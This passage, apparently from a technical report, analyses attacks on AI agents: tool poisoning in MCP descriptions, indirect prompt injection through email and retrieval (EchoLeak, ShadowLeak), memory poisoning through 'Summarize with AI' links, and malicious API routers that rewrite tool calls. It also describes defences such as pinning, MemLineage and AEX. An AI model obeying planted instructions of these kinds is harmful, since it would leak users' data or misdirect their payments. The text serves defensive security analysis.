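An SDK's text normally stays the same until the developer installs an update, but tool descriptions are less stable. DSPy's *Tools, ReAct, and MCP* explains that when a developer writes a tool as a function in the application's own code, the framework by default takes the description from the function's docstring, where the developer can read it. For tools on an MCP server, DSPy's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* shows the application connecting to the server, requesting its list of tools and converting each one with a single line of code. The application's source code contains no copy of these descriptions, so neither a review of that code nor a signature on it can cover them.

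Suppose Dana's firm connects its agent to a currency converter run by another company. In March an administrator reads the tool's description, which explains how to convert an amount, and approves the tool. In April the other company adds a sentence telling the model to attach the full invoice to every request. The agent fetches the new description the next time it connects, and Dana sees no change on her screen. If the firm's software recorded only that someone had approved the converter, it would treat the approval as still valid. An investigator might later find only the current description on the server, unless a log had kept the April one.

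A changed description is weak evidence of bad intent, because companies also update descriptions to correct mistakes and tell the model about new options. An attacker can also add an instruction before the tool is approved. *Privacy and security considerations for WebMCP* (Huang, 2025), a set of slides from Microsoft, gives the example of a weather tool whose name includes a demand for the user's location. People who work with MCP call this tool poisoning.

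The model also reads all its tool descriptions in one context, so text attached to one tool can affect how it uses another. The currency converter's description might include a sentence about payments, and the agent could act on that sentence without using the converter.

### Chrome's guidance for WebMCP

WebMCP applies the same idea to websites. A site can offer tools to an agent in the visitor's browser, where the agent may be working with the visitor's logins. In June 2026, Chrome for Developers (2026) published security guidance for people who build such agents. The guidance describes two kinds of attack. A malicious manifest is a tool definition with hidden instructions in its name, parameters or description. A contaminated output occurs when a tool, on a site that may be honest, returns someone else's text with an instruction in it, such as a user comment. Huang's slides had described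 both attacks in November 2025.

Chrome's guidance holds that nobody can guarantee safety inside the model, so it recommends defences around it. Ordinary software should restrict the agent to sites relevant to the task, reject overlong tool responses and ask the user to confirm actions. A classifier should scan tool descriptions before any tool runs and tool outputs afterwards. A second model, which Chrome calls a critic, should compare each planned tool call with the user's request, typically without seeing the untrusted text that may have misled the first model. In the converter example, a critic might well flag the invoice as unnecessary for a currency conversion.

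Chrome also recommends spotlighting, which means marking text so that the model treats it as information rather than instructions. The developer can put the text between special tags, or encode it in a way that makes it about a third longer but stops an attacker from faking the closing tag. Chrome's example applies this to tool outputs, which makes sense because an agent can use a weather forecast without following any instructions in it. Tool descriptions are harder to handle this way, because a model told to follow nothing in them would also ignore the legitimate guidance on using the tool.

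The advice on confirmation has a weakness because it lets agents rely on labels that sites set for their own tools. Chrome tells agent developers to assume that a tool changes something unless its description or a "read-only" label clearly indicates otherwise. In a companion guide for tool builders, updated in September, Chrome for Developers (2026) also describes labels that sites can set for high-stakes actions and for outputs that contain untrusted text. These labels are helpful when, for example, a shop uses them to warn agents about customer reviews it didn't write. But a malicious site could label a purchase as read-only, and an agent that relied on the label might skip the confirmation. It would be safer to let labels add a confirmation but never remove one, at least on sites that nobody has vetted.

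The companion guide recommends keeping each description under 500 characters so that agents don't reject it. A person could also read a description that short in under a minute, though a harmful instruction still fits easily within the limit. According to the guide, how to manage consent between the parties is still under discussion. Neither guide recommends keeping a copy of an approved description or asking for approval again when the text changes.

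### Pinning, hashing and asking again

An agent that pins a description keeps using the approved text until someone approves a replacement. With hashing, the agent stores a fingerprint of the approved text and compares it with the fingerprint of whatever the server sends next time. Either method would catch the April change to the currency converter, and neither should take much work to build. DSPy already stores a tool's description with the tool and saves it with the program, so a developer could compare the saved copy with the server's latest list.

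The agent's own software has to compute the fingerprint, because a server could attach a matching fingerprint to any text. The fingerprint should also cover the tool's name and parameters, since Huang's weather tool had its hidden instruction in the name. A new tool on an approved server should count as a change, because its description will be in the same context as the others. Even then, a router between the application and the model could alter the text after the comparison.

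Pinning can break a tool that has changed for good reasons. If the converter starts to require a date, an agent with the old description will keep sending requests without one. Someone eventually has to approve the new text. The administrator who approved the tool in March is probably a better choice than Dana, especially if the software highlights only the words that have changed. Dana works in accounts, and after several requests about corrected typos she is likely to approve the next one unread.

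These measures only protect the firm against changes to an approved description. If the description was hostile when the administrator approved it, the fingerprint will keep matching, just as the signature on version 1.84.0 was valid. The other company could also leave the description alone and change what its server does with the data it receives. Fingerprints can't catch contaminated outputs either, because outputs are supposed to differ between calls and there is no approved copy to compare them with. Pinning is also likely to work less well for websites, where an agent may be visiting for the first time and a site may have good reason to offer different tools on different pages.

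For those cases, the firm would do better to limit what a tool can receive. The application could reject any call to the converter that contains anything other than an amount and two currency codes. The request for the full invoice would then fail, whether the sentence asking for it had been in the description since March or was added in April. The description could still steer the agent's use of the payment tool, so that tool would need its own limits.

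## Retrieval and memory: instructions that arrive as documents

Dana's firm at least knows who runs the currency converter, because an administrator approved it. But nobody approves each email or web page that an agent reads, such as the stranger's message that Dana's agent found with the March invoice. If an agent has stored memory, a sentence from one document can also affect an answer months later.

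### From a mailbox to the context

A model's training doesn't cover a firm's private documents, so software called a retrieval pipeline has to find the relevant text and give it to the model. The usual steps are similar across products.

The software collects documents from places such as mailboxes, shared drives and websites, and extracts their text. It cuts the text into passages, often a few paragraphs long, because a whole archive wouldn't fit in the context. To index the passages, it typically converts each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so passages on similar subjects get similar numbers. When Dana asks about the printer invoice, the software converts her question the same way, ranks the passages by how closely their numbers match the question's, and inserts the best few into the context.

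| Step | Author or sender | Date | Access rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting | Email: the address it claims to come from. File: usually the account that saved it. Web page: the site's address, often no author | Usually available | Available if the software copies the permissions with the text |
| Cutting into passages | Lost unless the software copies it to every passage | Same | Same |
| Indexing | Survives only in a separate field | Same | Same, and out of date if someone later changes the permissions |
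| Ranking | Usually has no effect on the score | Sometimes favours recent passages | Used to remove passages the user may not open |
| Inserting | Lost unless the application writes it beside the passage | Same | Usually left out, since the check is over |

Even a careful label can name the wrong person. If a colleague forwards the stranger's email to Dana, the mail system records the colleague as the sender of the whole message, even though a passage retrieved from the middle may contain only the stranger's words.

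Developers have a strong reason to preserve access rights, because an assistant that ignored them would show employees each other's salaries. But access rights only determine who may read a passage. Dana may read any email addressed to her, so the stranger's message passes the check.

Extracting a page's text can also remove clues that a passage is out of place. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari et al., 2026) reports 5,200 trials in which 13 models processed web pages containing planted instructions. The models followed those instructions in up to 8% of trials when they received plain text, with the highest rates among smaller models, and in 0.2% to 1.1% when the page's structure was preserved. A model that sees the page's code can tell that a sentence is in an invisible element, but in plain text the same sentence looks like part of the article.

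### EchoLeak: an outsider's email in an employee's answer

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their email and files, and it can read whatever the employee can read. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security told Microsoft that an outsider could extract internal information through Copilot by sending one email. The flaw, CVE-2025-32711, became known as EchoLeak.

Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, describe how the mail system delivered the email like any other message, with a sender and a date. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, the retrieval software placed the email in the context beside internal documents. The model followed the outsider's text and put confidential details into its answer, formatted so that the employee's software sent them to an outside server when it displayed the answer. Security researchers call this a zero-click attack because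 the employee doesn't have to open the email or click anything, although they do have to use Copilot.

The researchers got past Copilot's filters against hostile prompts and outgoing links. The permission checks gave correct results, since the employee was allowed to receive the email and read the project files. But no check effectively stopped an outsider's text from controlling what happened to those files, which made Copilot a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler. The researchers said in TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* that an "underprivileged email" should not be able to relate to privileged data.

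The employee would have noticed at most something like a broken image. According to Reddy and Gujral, the answer gave no sign that an outside email had influenced it. This is a problem for any product that relies on the model to name its sources, because the text that changes the answer can also change the list of sources. The retrieval software could record the passages it inserts in a list the model can't edit. An investigator would still have to work out which passage changed the answer.

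Microsoft rated EchoLeak 9.3 out of 10, or critical. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) gave it 7.5, or high. Aqua Security's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) shows that NVD's score is based on the damage staying within the flawed component and affecting only confidentiality. A similar Copilot flaw from October 2025 also has a score of 9.3. STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* (2025) shows that this score is based on the damage crossing into another component and slightly affecting data integrity. If Microsoft scored EchoLeak the same way, the two ratings differ largely on whether an email that gets at company files has crossed a boundary. It surely has, so the higher score seems better.

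Microsoft started repairs in April 2025, deployed a fix on its own servers in May and published its advisory on 11 June. Customers had nothing to install. Microsoft said it knew of no exploitation against customers, and Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users to the first-ever "zero-click" AI* reported that, according to Microsoft, bad actors had not accessed sensitive user data. Unlike AWS in the Amazon Q case, Microsoft runs the affected service and could search its own records, though outsiders can't repeat the search. Customers also can't check a version number, and the vulnerability database GCVE has only a dash in that field.

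Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of an attacker's prompt causing real data theft from a production system, but it has no known victim and is more accurately called a demonstration against a live product. Willison (2025) describes it as an extended version of an attack already seen in a dozen products. He argues that such attacks become possible whenever a system combines access to private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out.

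A related attack, Shadowleak, affected ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when a user had connected it to Gmail. A planted email again led to inbox data being sent out in a web request. OpenAI's servers made that request, so the company whose data leaked might have found no trace of it in its own browsers or computers. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the researchers reported success in all their repeated controlled tests.

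Reddy and Gujral recommend keeping outside text apart from internal documents, or at least marking it as external, much as Chrome's spotlighting does. Excluding outside text is more reliable than marking it, but it also removes useful text. Microsoft reportedly added options to stop Copilot from using external messages in some contexts, and a firm that applied such a rule to Dana's agent would lose the supplier's invoice along with the stranger's email. Like David C, Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, doesn't expect a one-time fix.

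### Planted instructions on the open web

EchoLeak shows that planted text can work, but not how often people plant it. Google and the security company Forcepoint each tried to find out, as Help Net Security reported in *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*.

Google searched Common Crawl, a public archive with monthly snapshots of two to three billion web pages, for phrases typical of prompt injection. It used its Gemini model to classify each match as a real attempt or part of an article about prompt injection, then had people review the results. Many of the planted instructions were pranks, such as telling an assistant to change its tone. Others were meant to add useful context to a summary, promote a business or keep AI agents away. A small number were meant to steal data, and some were meant to delete files on the user's machine, though Google thought the deletion attempts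 were unlikely to succeed.

Between November 2025 and February 2026, the malicious category grew by 32%. Google published no absolute numbers, so this could mean a rise from 100 cases to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200. The figure also doesn't show how many agents read the text or obeyed it. The snapshots span only four months, and the archive leaves out most social media.

Khodayari and colleagues searched about half of the October 2025 archive, covering 1.2 billion URLs, and confirmed 12,075 planted instructions on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million. The pages belonged to just 285 hosts (roughly, separate websites). The search looked for known phrases, so the true number of planted instructions is probably higher.

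This concentration is a good reason to be cautious about the 32% rise. In the wider collection, which also drew on two other search services, one host had put the same sentence on 540 pages, telling models to treat each page as the authoritative source on its subject. If Google was counting pages, a few site owners could produce a large percentage rise by changing their templates, without any new attackers.

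The site's operator wrote 80.6% of the instructions in the archive. Another 17.6% came from people who supplied content such as job advertisements, and 1.8% came from users, for example in comments. So a record that lists only the source domain, such as example.com, would usually identify the right party, but it would wrongly attribute a visitor's comment to the site.

Many of the operators had defensible aims. Of the 15,387 instructions in the wider collection, 4,093 were meant to protect personal information or copyright and 3,096 to detect AI bots, while only 13 were meant to extract secrets. (One instruction can have several aims.) A publisher can reasonably ask bots not to copy its articles, but it has no authority over what Dana's agent does with her firm's money.

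Forcepoint found text aimed at payments, including one example that specified a complete PayPal transaction for agents able to make payments. Neither Forcepoint nor Google found evidence of sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, although Forcepoint suspected that some authors shared tools. Google expects attempts to become more numerous and sophisticated, which is plausible as more agents gain access to payments. Its published figures are too limited to show how quickly that is happening.

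### A preference the user never stated

When an instruction comes from a web page or an email, an investigator can at least look at what the model read just before it acted. This doesn't work for instructions stored in memory, because the model may have read the original source much earlier. Microsoft (2026) reported in February that companies were using AI memory to promote themselves through buttons labelled "Summarize with AI".

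The buttons rely on an ordinary feature of AI assistants, which lets a link contain a prompt that loads when someone clicks. The companies used these prompts to ask for a summary of the page and then tell the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it in future. Some prompts included whole paragraphs of marketing copy.

Microsoft reviewed AI-related links in email traffic during a 60-day period and found 50 distinct prompts of this kind from 31 companies. (In its summary, Microsoft wrote "over 50" and counted 14 industries.) All the companies were real businesses, and one sold security products. Free software for adding such buttons was already available, advertised as a way to help websites "build presence in AI memory".

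These figures count attempts, and Microsoft doesn't report how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the note or how many recommendations changed. It says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce several behaviours reported earlier. The sample came from email, so it can't show how common the buttons are on the web.

Microsoft illustrates the danger with an invented finance chief who asks an assistant to compare cloud suppliers. The assistant strongly recommends one, and the company signs a contract worth millions. Weeks earlier, the finance chief had clicked a summary button on a blog, and the prompt behind it had added praise for that supplier to the assistant's memory.

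The recommendation would not reveal this. The link put its text into the field where users type, so the assistant received it as the user's own message. If the assistant then saved only the conclusion that this supplier is the best, the note would contain neither the link nor the page. By the time the finance chief asks about suppliers, the blog is no longer in the context, and the note looks like the user's preference. The model may also have good independent reasons to recommend the supplier, and the answer would read much the same either way.

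The wording of a stored note doesn't show whether the user intended it, because "Remember this supplier as a trusted source" is also something a user might legitimately ask. Microsoft also warns that once an assistant trusts a whole site, it may extend that trust to comments that strangers post there. The harmful text then comes from a commenter, though the stored preference names only the site.

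Microsoft advises users to review their saved memories and delete any they don't remember creating. This is worth doing, but people forget preferences they did state. Microsoft also suggests asking the assistant why it recommends something and requesting references. That might reveal the note, but the model could also give plausible reasons without mentioning it.

Security teams have better evidence, since they can search email and click records for links that point to assistants and contain words such as "remember" or "trusted source". But the searches Microsoft describes cover at most the past 30 days. If Dana had clicked such a link in January and the agent had used the resulting note for a payment in March, a search after the payment would have missed the click.

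### Keeping the ancestry of a note

The assistant has to record the information when it saves the note. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to trace what agents do, recommends that each memory include the type of source, the time, the agent that wrote it, the supporting evidence, how the agent transformed that evidence, and any later changes. If the agent stores only the text, as with Dana's January note about Hallam Print, someone checking it later can judge whether it sounds right but can't tell what it was based on.

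In *MemLineage*, Ouyang and Hou (2026) built a memory system that stores this ancestry and uses it to block actions. Each entry contains its text, writer, time and trust level, plus fingerprints of the original source and of the context when it was written. It also lists its "parents", the earlier entries that influenced it, each with a score from 0 to 1 for the strength of its influence. The writer signs the whole entry, so changing the trust level afterwards breaks the signature. Entries go into a log that only allows additions, and deleting one leaves a marker.

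A signature by itself would not be enough. Suppose the agent reads the stranger's email, summarises it and saves the summary. The agent really did write the summary, so its signature is valid, even though the content came from the stranger. Ouyang and Hou therefore pass the trust level down from parent to child. Level 0 means trusted, 1 means derived from trusted entries, 2 means derived from untrusted ones, and 3 means external. For a new entry c with parents p, the rule is:

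trust(c) = the highest trust(p) among parents whose influence score w(p, c) is above a threshold τ

A higher number means less trust, so an item gets the level of its least trusted parent whose influence is above τ. If τ is 0.3 and the January note rests on Dana's remark (level 0, influence 0.6) and the stranger's email (level 3, influence 0.9), the note gets level 3. A supplier list that the agent later compiles from the note also gets level 3, as long as the note's influence on the list is above 0.3.

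The simplest way to score influence is to give every entry in the context a score of 1. This catches every recorded parent but also marks notes as untrusted because of documents that didn't influence them. Alternatively, a second model can estimate each entry's influence, which is more selective but requires an extra model call for every note. Ouyang and Hou also describe a method that uses the model's internal attention values, but leave testing it for later.

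The agent can still recall a note derived from an untrusted source and use it to answer ordinary questions. But when the agent calls a sensitive tool, such as one that sends money or email, the system checks which memory entries the values in the call depend on. A firm could specify that the recipient of a transfer may come from a trusted bill or a new request by the user, but never from an outside to-do list. If a value has the wrong origin, the system can refuse the call, ask the user, or replace the value with one from a permitted source.

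The main tests used scripted attacks instead of a live model:

| What the attacker plants | No defence | Signatures only | MemLineage |
|---|---|---|---|
| An entry signed by an unregistered writer | Succeeds | Blocked | Blocked |
| An entry the agent saves through a normal route | Succeeds | Succeeds | Blocked |
| Text the agent rewrites and saves as its own note | Succeeds | Succeeds | Blocked |

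Because the script fixes every step, each cell shows whether the mechanism works as designed, not how often attacks succeed against real agents. The system also let through all four harmless tasks in the test set. Its storage and checking steps each took less than a millisecond, excluding time spent running any second model.

The tests with live models were small. A model summarised an outside document in one session and recalled the summary in the next. GPT-5.3-Codex made the forbidden call in 5 of 20 trials without a defence and in none with MemLineage, though with so few trials the true rate with MemLineage could still be as high as 16%. A smaller model, GPT-5.4 mini, gave similar results over 10 trials. GPT-5.2 never attempted the call, even without the defence.

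Ouyang and Hou also used six banking cases from AgentDojo, a public set of agent tasks with planted instructions. Without a defence, the attack succeeded in one of the six cases, and in all six when they set up the agent to trust records returned by its tools. MemLineage blocked every attack in both settings. When the software only refused the bad call, the bill often went unpaid, and the agent that trusted tool records completed two of the six original tasks. It completed four when the software could replace the attacker's values with trusted ones.

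Those trusted values came from the benchmark's own answers. Ouyang and Hou say that in a real product they would have to come from something like an authenticated invoice in a banking system. Dana's firm has no such source, because Hallam Print's invoice and the stranger's message both arrived by email. If the firm treats all outside email as external, the system blocks the real payment too. If it trusts invoices from known suppliers, someone has to verify that an email really came from Hallam Print, and the lineage rule can't do that.

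The rule also depends on a complete list of parents. If an entry has no recorded parent, or none with a score above the threshold, the system treats it as trusted by default. Ouyang and Hou first describe this as conservative, since the system doesn't invent an untrusted ancestor. They later acknowledge that it is the most permissive choice for the check on sensitive actions. It seems the wrong default for a payment system.

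Repeated summarising causes the same problem more gradually. In one scripted test, the influence score starts at 0.9 and falls by 30% with each further summary, so the fifth score is about 0.22 (0.9 × 0.7⁴). With a threshold of 0.3, the warning disappears at that step, and a note derived from an outside document counts as trusted. A lower threshold keeps the warning for longer. A stricter setting also refuses sensitive actions based on notes without parents, but it blocked one of the four harmless tasks, in which the user had saved an instruction to send an email. The user would have to confirm that instruction again.

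MemLineage would not have stopped EchoLeak, because the attack email did not pass through memory. Systems that label data within a single run, such as FIDES, come closer to addressing that kind of attack, though their labels disappear when the run ends.

Ouyang and Hou's system would probably also have missed the "Summarize with AI" notes, because it trusts a user's prompts and a prompt from a link arrives as if the user had written it. Even if the system had marked the note as external, it would have let the answer through, because recommending a supplier isn't a sensitive tool call. An assistant could do better by recording that a link had supplied the prompt and showing this beside any recommendation that draws on the note. The finance chief would then see that the praise for the supplier came from a button on a blog.

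## API routers: intermediaries that can rewrite requests and replies

Dana's request, the memory note and the supplier's invoice all pass through the router on their way to the model, and the model's tool calls come back the same way. The router's operator can change a tool call directly, whereas someone who plants text in an email depends on the model to follow it.

### Why encryption doesn't keep the router out

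TLS, the encryption that protects most web traffic, secures a connection between two parties. Dana's application has one TLS connection to the router, and the router has another to the model's provider. The router decrypts each request and encrypts it again before sending it on, then does the same with the reply. Between those steps, it holds everything as plain text. According to *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026), this includes prompts, tool definitions, tool calls and their results, and any passwords or keys in the traffic.

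A router needs this access for its ordinary work. It checks the customer's key, picks one of its own accounts with a provider, attaches that account's key, forwards the request and counts tokens for billing. In return, the customer can switch between models from several companies without rewriting the application.

Some routers change the text for good reasons, and a rule against all rewriting would forbid those changes too. Companies often call a router they run themselves a gateway. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes one at a financial-services firm. Where the data require it, the gateway blocks personal and payment details, removes them or replaces them with pseudonyms before a prompt reaches an outside provider. If Dana's firm ran something similar, the gateway might replace Hallam Print's account number with a placeholder and put the real number back into the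 payment call.

If an outside router puts a different account number into the call, the call is still well-formed, so the application executes it and logs it under the assistant's role tag. An investigator reading that log would conclude that the model had chosen the account. The provider may have a record of the original reply, but the request came from the router's own account, so the provider may not know of Dana's firm.

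Training the model to resist prompt injection doesn't help here, because the model's own output was correct.

### What researchers found on sale

*Your Agent Is Mine* (Liu, Shou and colleagues, April 2026) reported tests of 428 routers. The researchers bought access to 28 through the Chinese online marketplaces Taobao and Xianyu and through shops hosted on Shopify, and collected 400 free ones from public online communities. According to the blog post *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, they registered an account with each router, ran a coding agent through it in an isolated environment, executed every tool call that came back and watched what happened. They also let the routers see planted credentials, such as keys to cloud accounts that the researchers owned and monitored.

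Nine routers, one paid and eight free, inserted malicious code. Seventeen accessed the planted cloud credentials, and one took cryptocurrency from a wallet whose key the researchers had exposed. Two of the nine hid what they were doing. One waited for 50 requests before inserting code, and the other did so only when the agent was working without approvals on projects in two programming languages. A short test would have missed both, so nine is best read as a minimum.

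Liu and colleagues also examined how leaked keys or weak security could make an apparently honest router dangerous. They leaked an OpenAI key, and other people used it to generate 100 million tokens. Their weakly secured decoys handled two billion billed tokens and exposed 99 credentials across 440 sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The researchers also counted 401 sessions already running without step-by-step approval.

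The 2.1% rate (nine of 428 routers) applies to a particular kind of seller. More than nine in ten of the routers were free services from public communities, and the paid ones came from online marketplaces and small shops. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* describes resellers that collect customers' requests and sell the logs. It also cites a test in which a model sold as Gemini 2.5 scored 37% on a set of medical questions, against about 84% through Google's own API. A company that signs contracts with large customers has more to lose from being caught, and the sample can't be used to estimate how often such companies misbehave. The estimate is imprecise even for paid marketplace routers. One of the 28 was bad, so if the sample was random, the true share could be anywhere from nearly zero to about 18%.

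Attackers can also compromise established router software. Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*, cite LiteLLM, an open-source router whose packaged image people have downloaded more than 240 million times. In March 2026, two malicious versions of LiteLLM appeared on the main public site for Python packages and collected credentials from the machines that ran them. As with Amazon Q, a customer who carefully chose a reputable product could still have received an intruder's code.

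A November study, *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), tested 20 relays (another word for routers) that sold access to GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5. To study services closer to what an ordinary developer might buy, the researchers required most of the sample to have an English interface, public prices and payment by card or PayPal. They confirmed no injected code in 3,332 responses. But they sent single harmless requests, without a working agent or any credentials to steal, so the test would miss a router that injects code only when it detects a suitable target. The sample was also small. If 2.1% of all routers injected code, a random sample of 20 would include none of them about 65% of the time. Wu and colleagues warn against combining their rates with those from agent tests.

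The study found two problems that bear on provenance. One was that, in the first round, four relays returned tool calls even though the request had explicitly disabled tools. None did so in the second round, 11 to 18 days later, and the study does not establish why the calls appeared. An application can guard against this by rejecting any tool call it did not permit.

For identical requests, five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API. The relays may have added text to the requests or changed how they count tokens. Wu and colleagues could not tell which, though one relay did bill for the extra tokens. If the relays added text, the model was reading up to roughly 45,000 English words that the customer had never seen.

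### What a coding agent does with an altered reply

Liu and colleagues counted bad routers. In July, Fu and colleagues tested whether four coding agents (Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode) would act on an altered reply.

The researchers wrote 400 harmful tool calls by hand, covering malicious commands, faulty code, theft of private data and tampering with software packages. They tried each one on three tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real bug reports from public projects, which gave 1,200 runs for each setting. To isolate the router's effect, they recorded the provider's replies during a clean run, then replayed them to the agent with one altered.

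None of the agents blocked any of the altered calls at any level of subtlety the researchers tried, from crude replacement to a reply whose explanation matched the harmful action.

More restrictive modes didn't help. Claude Code's planning mode is supposed to be read-only, but the researchers found that only text in the prompt enforced this, so a call inserted by the router still ran. Some agents ask a second model to review risky actions, but those requests went through the same router, which could tamper with them too. Fu and colleagues left out Claude Code's default mode, in which a person approves actions as they come up, so the study doesn't show how many altered calls a human would have caught.

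The result of zero out of 1,200 mostly reflects a missing check rather than the agents' intelligence. The agent's software executes calls that arrive in the right format, and it had no way to verify whether the model had written them.

A user who only checked whether the agent had fixed the bug would often have seen nothing wrong afterwards either. In a comparison of four models used with Claude Code, the task completion rate fell by less than one percentage point with the two DeepSeek models and by about seven points with Kimi and Qwen.

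Fu and colleagues then added two defences. A list of permitted websites and software packages stopped 31% to 44% of the harmful calls. A reviewing model, which the agent reached without using the router, stopped 39% to 64%, depending on the reviewer and the type of alteration. Both defences also blocked harmless calls, which made up 30% to 44% of everything the list blocked and 9% to 53% of what the reviewers blocked.

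These percentages apply to a hand-written set of attacks on three tasks, with each combination run once. A real attacker might choose calls that are easier or harder to spot. Both defences check whether a call looks dangerous, and a payment of 412 euros to the wrong account looks much like a payment to the right one. To catch that change, the application needs evidence of what the model produced.

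### AEX: a signed link between request and reply

*AEX* (Guan, March 2026), short for Attestation EXtension, proposes a way to provide that evidence. The provider would sign a statement, called an attestation, connecting a particular request to a particular reply. The attestation would go into one extra field of the reply, and the rest of the reply would keep its usual form.

Requests and replies are normally written in JSON, a text format made up of named fields. Two programs can write the same JSON with different spacing or with the fields in a different order, so AEX first converts it to a standard form. It then computes a hash, the same kind of fingerprint that AWS published for the bad version of its extension. For the request, the formula is:

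request_commit = SHA-256(AEX-REQ-V1 ‖ JCS(BoundRequestInput(R, B, N)))

R is the client's request without the attestation field. B specifies which parts of the request the client wants to protect, and N is an optional random value, called a nonce, that the client chooses. BoundRequestInput combines the protected parts of R with B and N. JCS is the conversion to standard form, ‖ joins two pieces of data end to end, and SHA-256 is a hash function. The label AEX-REQ-V1 prevents a hash of a request from being mistaken for a hash of something else.

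The client can protect the whole request, everything except named fields, or only named fields. In the last case, B can list a field that the request doesn't contain, and the hash also records that the field is absent.

For an ordinary reply O, again without its attestation field, the formula is simpler:

output_commit = SHA-256(AEX-RESP-V1 ‖ JCS(O))

The provider signs a statement containing both hashes. Dana's application computes the same two hashes from the request it sent and the reply it received, then checks the signature with the provider's public key. If a router changed the account number in the payment call, the second hash won't match. If the router attaches an attestation from an older conversation, the first hash won't match, as long as the application uses a new nonce each time.

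A router could also delete the attestation. AEX lets a client require one, and a service that can't provide it should return an error. But a dishonest router can ignore this requirement, so the application itself has to reject replies without an attestation.

### A worked example: the field that should not be there

Suppose Dana's application sends the model a request to summarise an invoice. The task needs no tools, so the request has a "model" field and a "messages" field but no "tools" field. The application tells AEX to protect all three field names. On the way, the router adds a "tools" field containing a tool definition. The model will read the tool's description as guidance, much as it reads text that an SDK adds.

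The hashes in the table are invented and shortened.

| | Dana's application | Provider |
|---|---|---|
| Fields to protect | model, messages, tools | model, messages, tools |
| Fields present | model, messages | model, messages, tools |
| Fields recorded as absent | tools | none |
| Nonce | 58213 | 58213 |
| request_commit | 3f9c… | b20e… |

The provider signs b20e…, the hash of the request it received. The application compares this with 3f9c…, the hash of the request it sent, and discards the reply because the two don't match. The model has processed the added text by then, but the application hasn't acted on the reply.

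The router can't replace b20e… with 3f9c… without breaking the provider's signature. Telling the provider that the client wanted to protect only "model" and "messages" also fails, because both sides include the list of protected fields in what they hash.

The example works only because the developer listed "tools". If the application had listed only "model" and "messages", the hashes would have matched and the added field would have gone unnoticed. Protecting the whole request avoids that mistake, but even a harmless tracking number added by a gateway then causes a mismatch.

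### Receipts for permitted changes

AEX allows trusted intermediaries to rewrite requests if they sign a receipt. Besides the hash of the original request, the attestation then contains a second hash for the rewritten request, R′:

effective_request_commit = SHA-256(AEX-REQ-V1 ‖ JCS(BoundRequestInput(R′, B, N)))

B and N have to stay the same, so an intermediary can't use a receipt to weaken the client's original rule.

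If the firm's gateway swaps an account number for a placeholder, its receipt gives the request's hash before and after the change. If a second gateway changes the request again, its receipt must start with the last hash in the first receipt. The final hash must match effective_request_commit. Dana's application accepts the chain only if it trusts everyone who signed a step.

The provider likewise signs a receipt for its original reply, and each intermediary signs one for its own change. When the gateway puts the real account number back into the payment call, it signs the receipt for the final version. The firm therefore has to trust the gateway for the account number, which is the value an attacker would most want to change.

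A receipt also contains little detail about the change. In Guan's examples, it lists the signer and a policy, such as one for tidying up the request's format, but it contains hashes instead of the old and new text. An investigator could prove that the gateway had altered the request, but would have to ask the gateway's operator what changed.

### Replies that arrive in pieces

Models often send a reply in small chunks as they produce it. A router could drop a chunk, add one or change their order, so AEX links them in a chain. Each chunk Cᵢ gets its own hash, which includes its position i:

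Hᵢ = SHA-256(AEX-CHUNK-V1 ‖ i ‖ JCS(Cᵢ))

The chain starts from the request. Here r is the hash of the original request, and e is the hash of the rewritten one, or r again if nobody rewrote it:

chain₀ = SHA-256(AEX-STREAM-V1 ‖ r ‖ e)

Each chunk then extends the chain, and the last link (after n chunks) stands for the whole reply:

chainᵢ = SHA-256(chainᵢ₋₁ ‖ Hᵢ)

output_commit = chainₙ

In a reply of three chunks, the provider signs chain₃. If the router drops the third chunk, the application can compute only chain₂, which doesn't match. Swapping the first two chunks also changes every link after the starting point.

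The provider can sign checkpoints while it sends a reply. If the connection breaks, the application can still verify that everything up to the last checkpoint is genuine. AEX doesn't allow checkpoints when an intermediary rewrites the reply, because the provider's signature would refer to text that the client never received. The application has to wait for the end of the reply before it can verify any part of it. An agent that starts executing tool calls while the reply is still arriving would have to wait too, or go without the protection.

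### The limits of an attestation

Guan says that AEX's signature doesn't prove that there were no "hidden prompts, private retrieval, or server-side policy text". The system messages that OpenAI reserves for itself would not appear in the attestation unless OpenAI chose to declare them. AEX also doesn't show which version of a model produced the reply, or whether the reply is true.

AEX also depends on trusting the signer. Guan writes that "AEX does not rescue the system" if the signer is malicious or the client trusts the wrong one. A dishonest router could publish its own key, sign its altered replies and pass the signature check. The application therefore needs its own list of acceptable signers that excludes any router it doesn't trust.

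Guan built a prototype and tested it on a single computer with a simulated provider. Checking a reply took a median of 0.5 to 1.5 milliseconds across five scenarios, and all 100 timed runs succeeded. These results are good evidence that the extra computation is small, but they don't show how the system would perform over the internet or whether separate companies' software would compute the same hashes.

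The larger obstacle is that providers would have to take part. Liu and colleagues reported in April that no provider enforced integrity between the client and the model. If only the router signs the reply, the client can confirm that the router sent it but still can't tell whether the router changed it.

*Rewriting the Response Path* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, May 2026) proposes that providers sign only the part of a reply that causes an action. A router can then reformat the surrounding explanation without a receipt. The researchers' software rejected none of 694 unaltered replies and added a median of about three milliseconds per call on their own gateway. The drawback is that a router could change the explanation and leave the tool call alone, which matters if a person reads the explanation before approving the call.

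### Routers sealed in hardware

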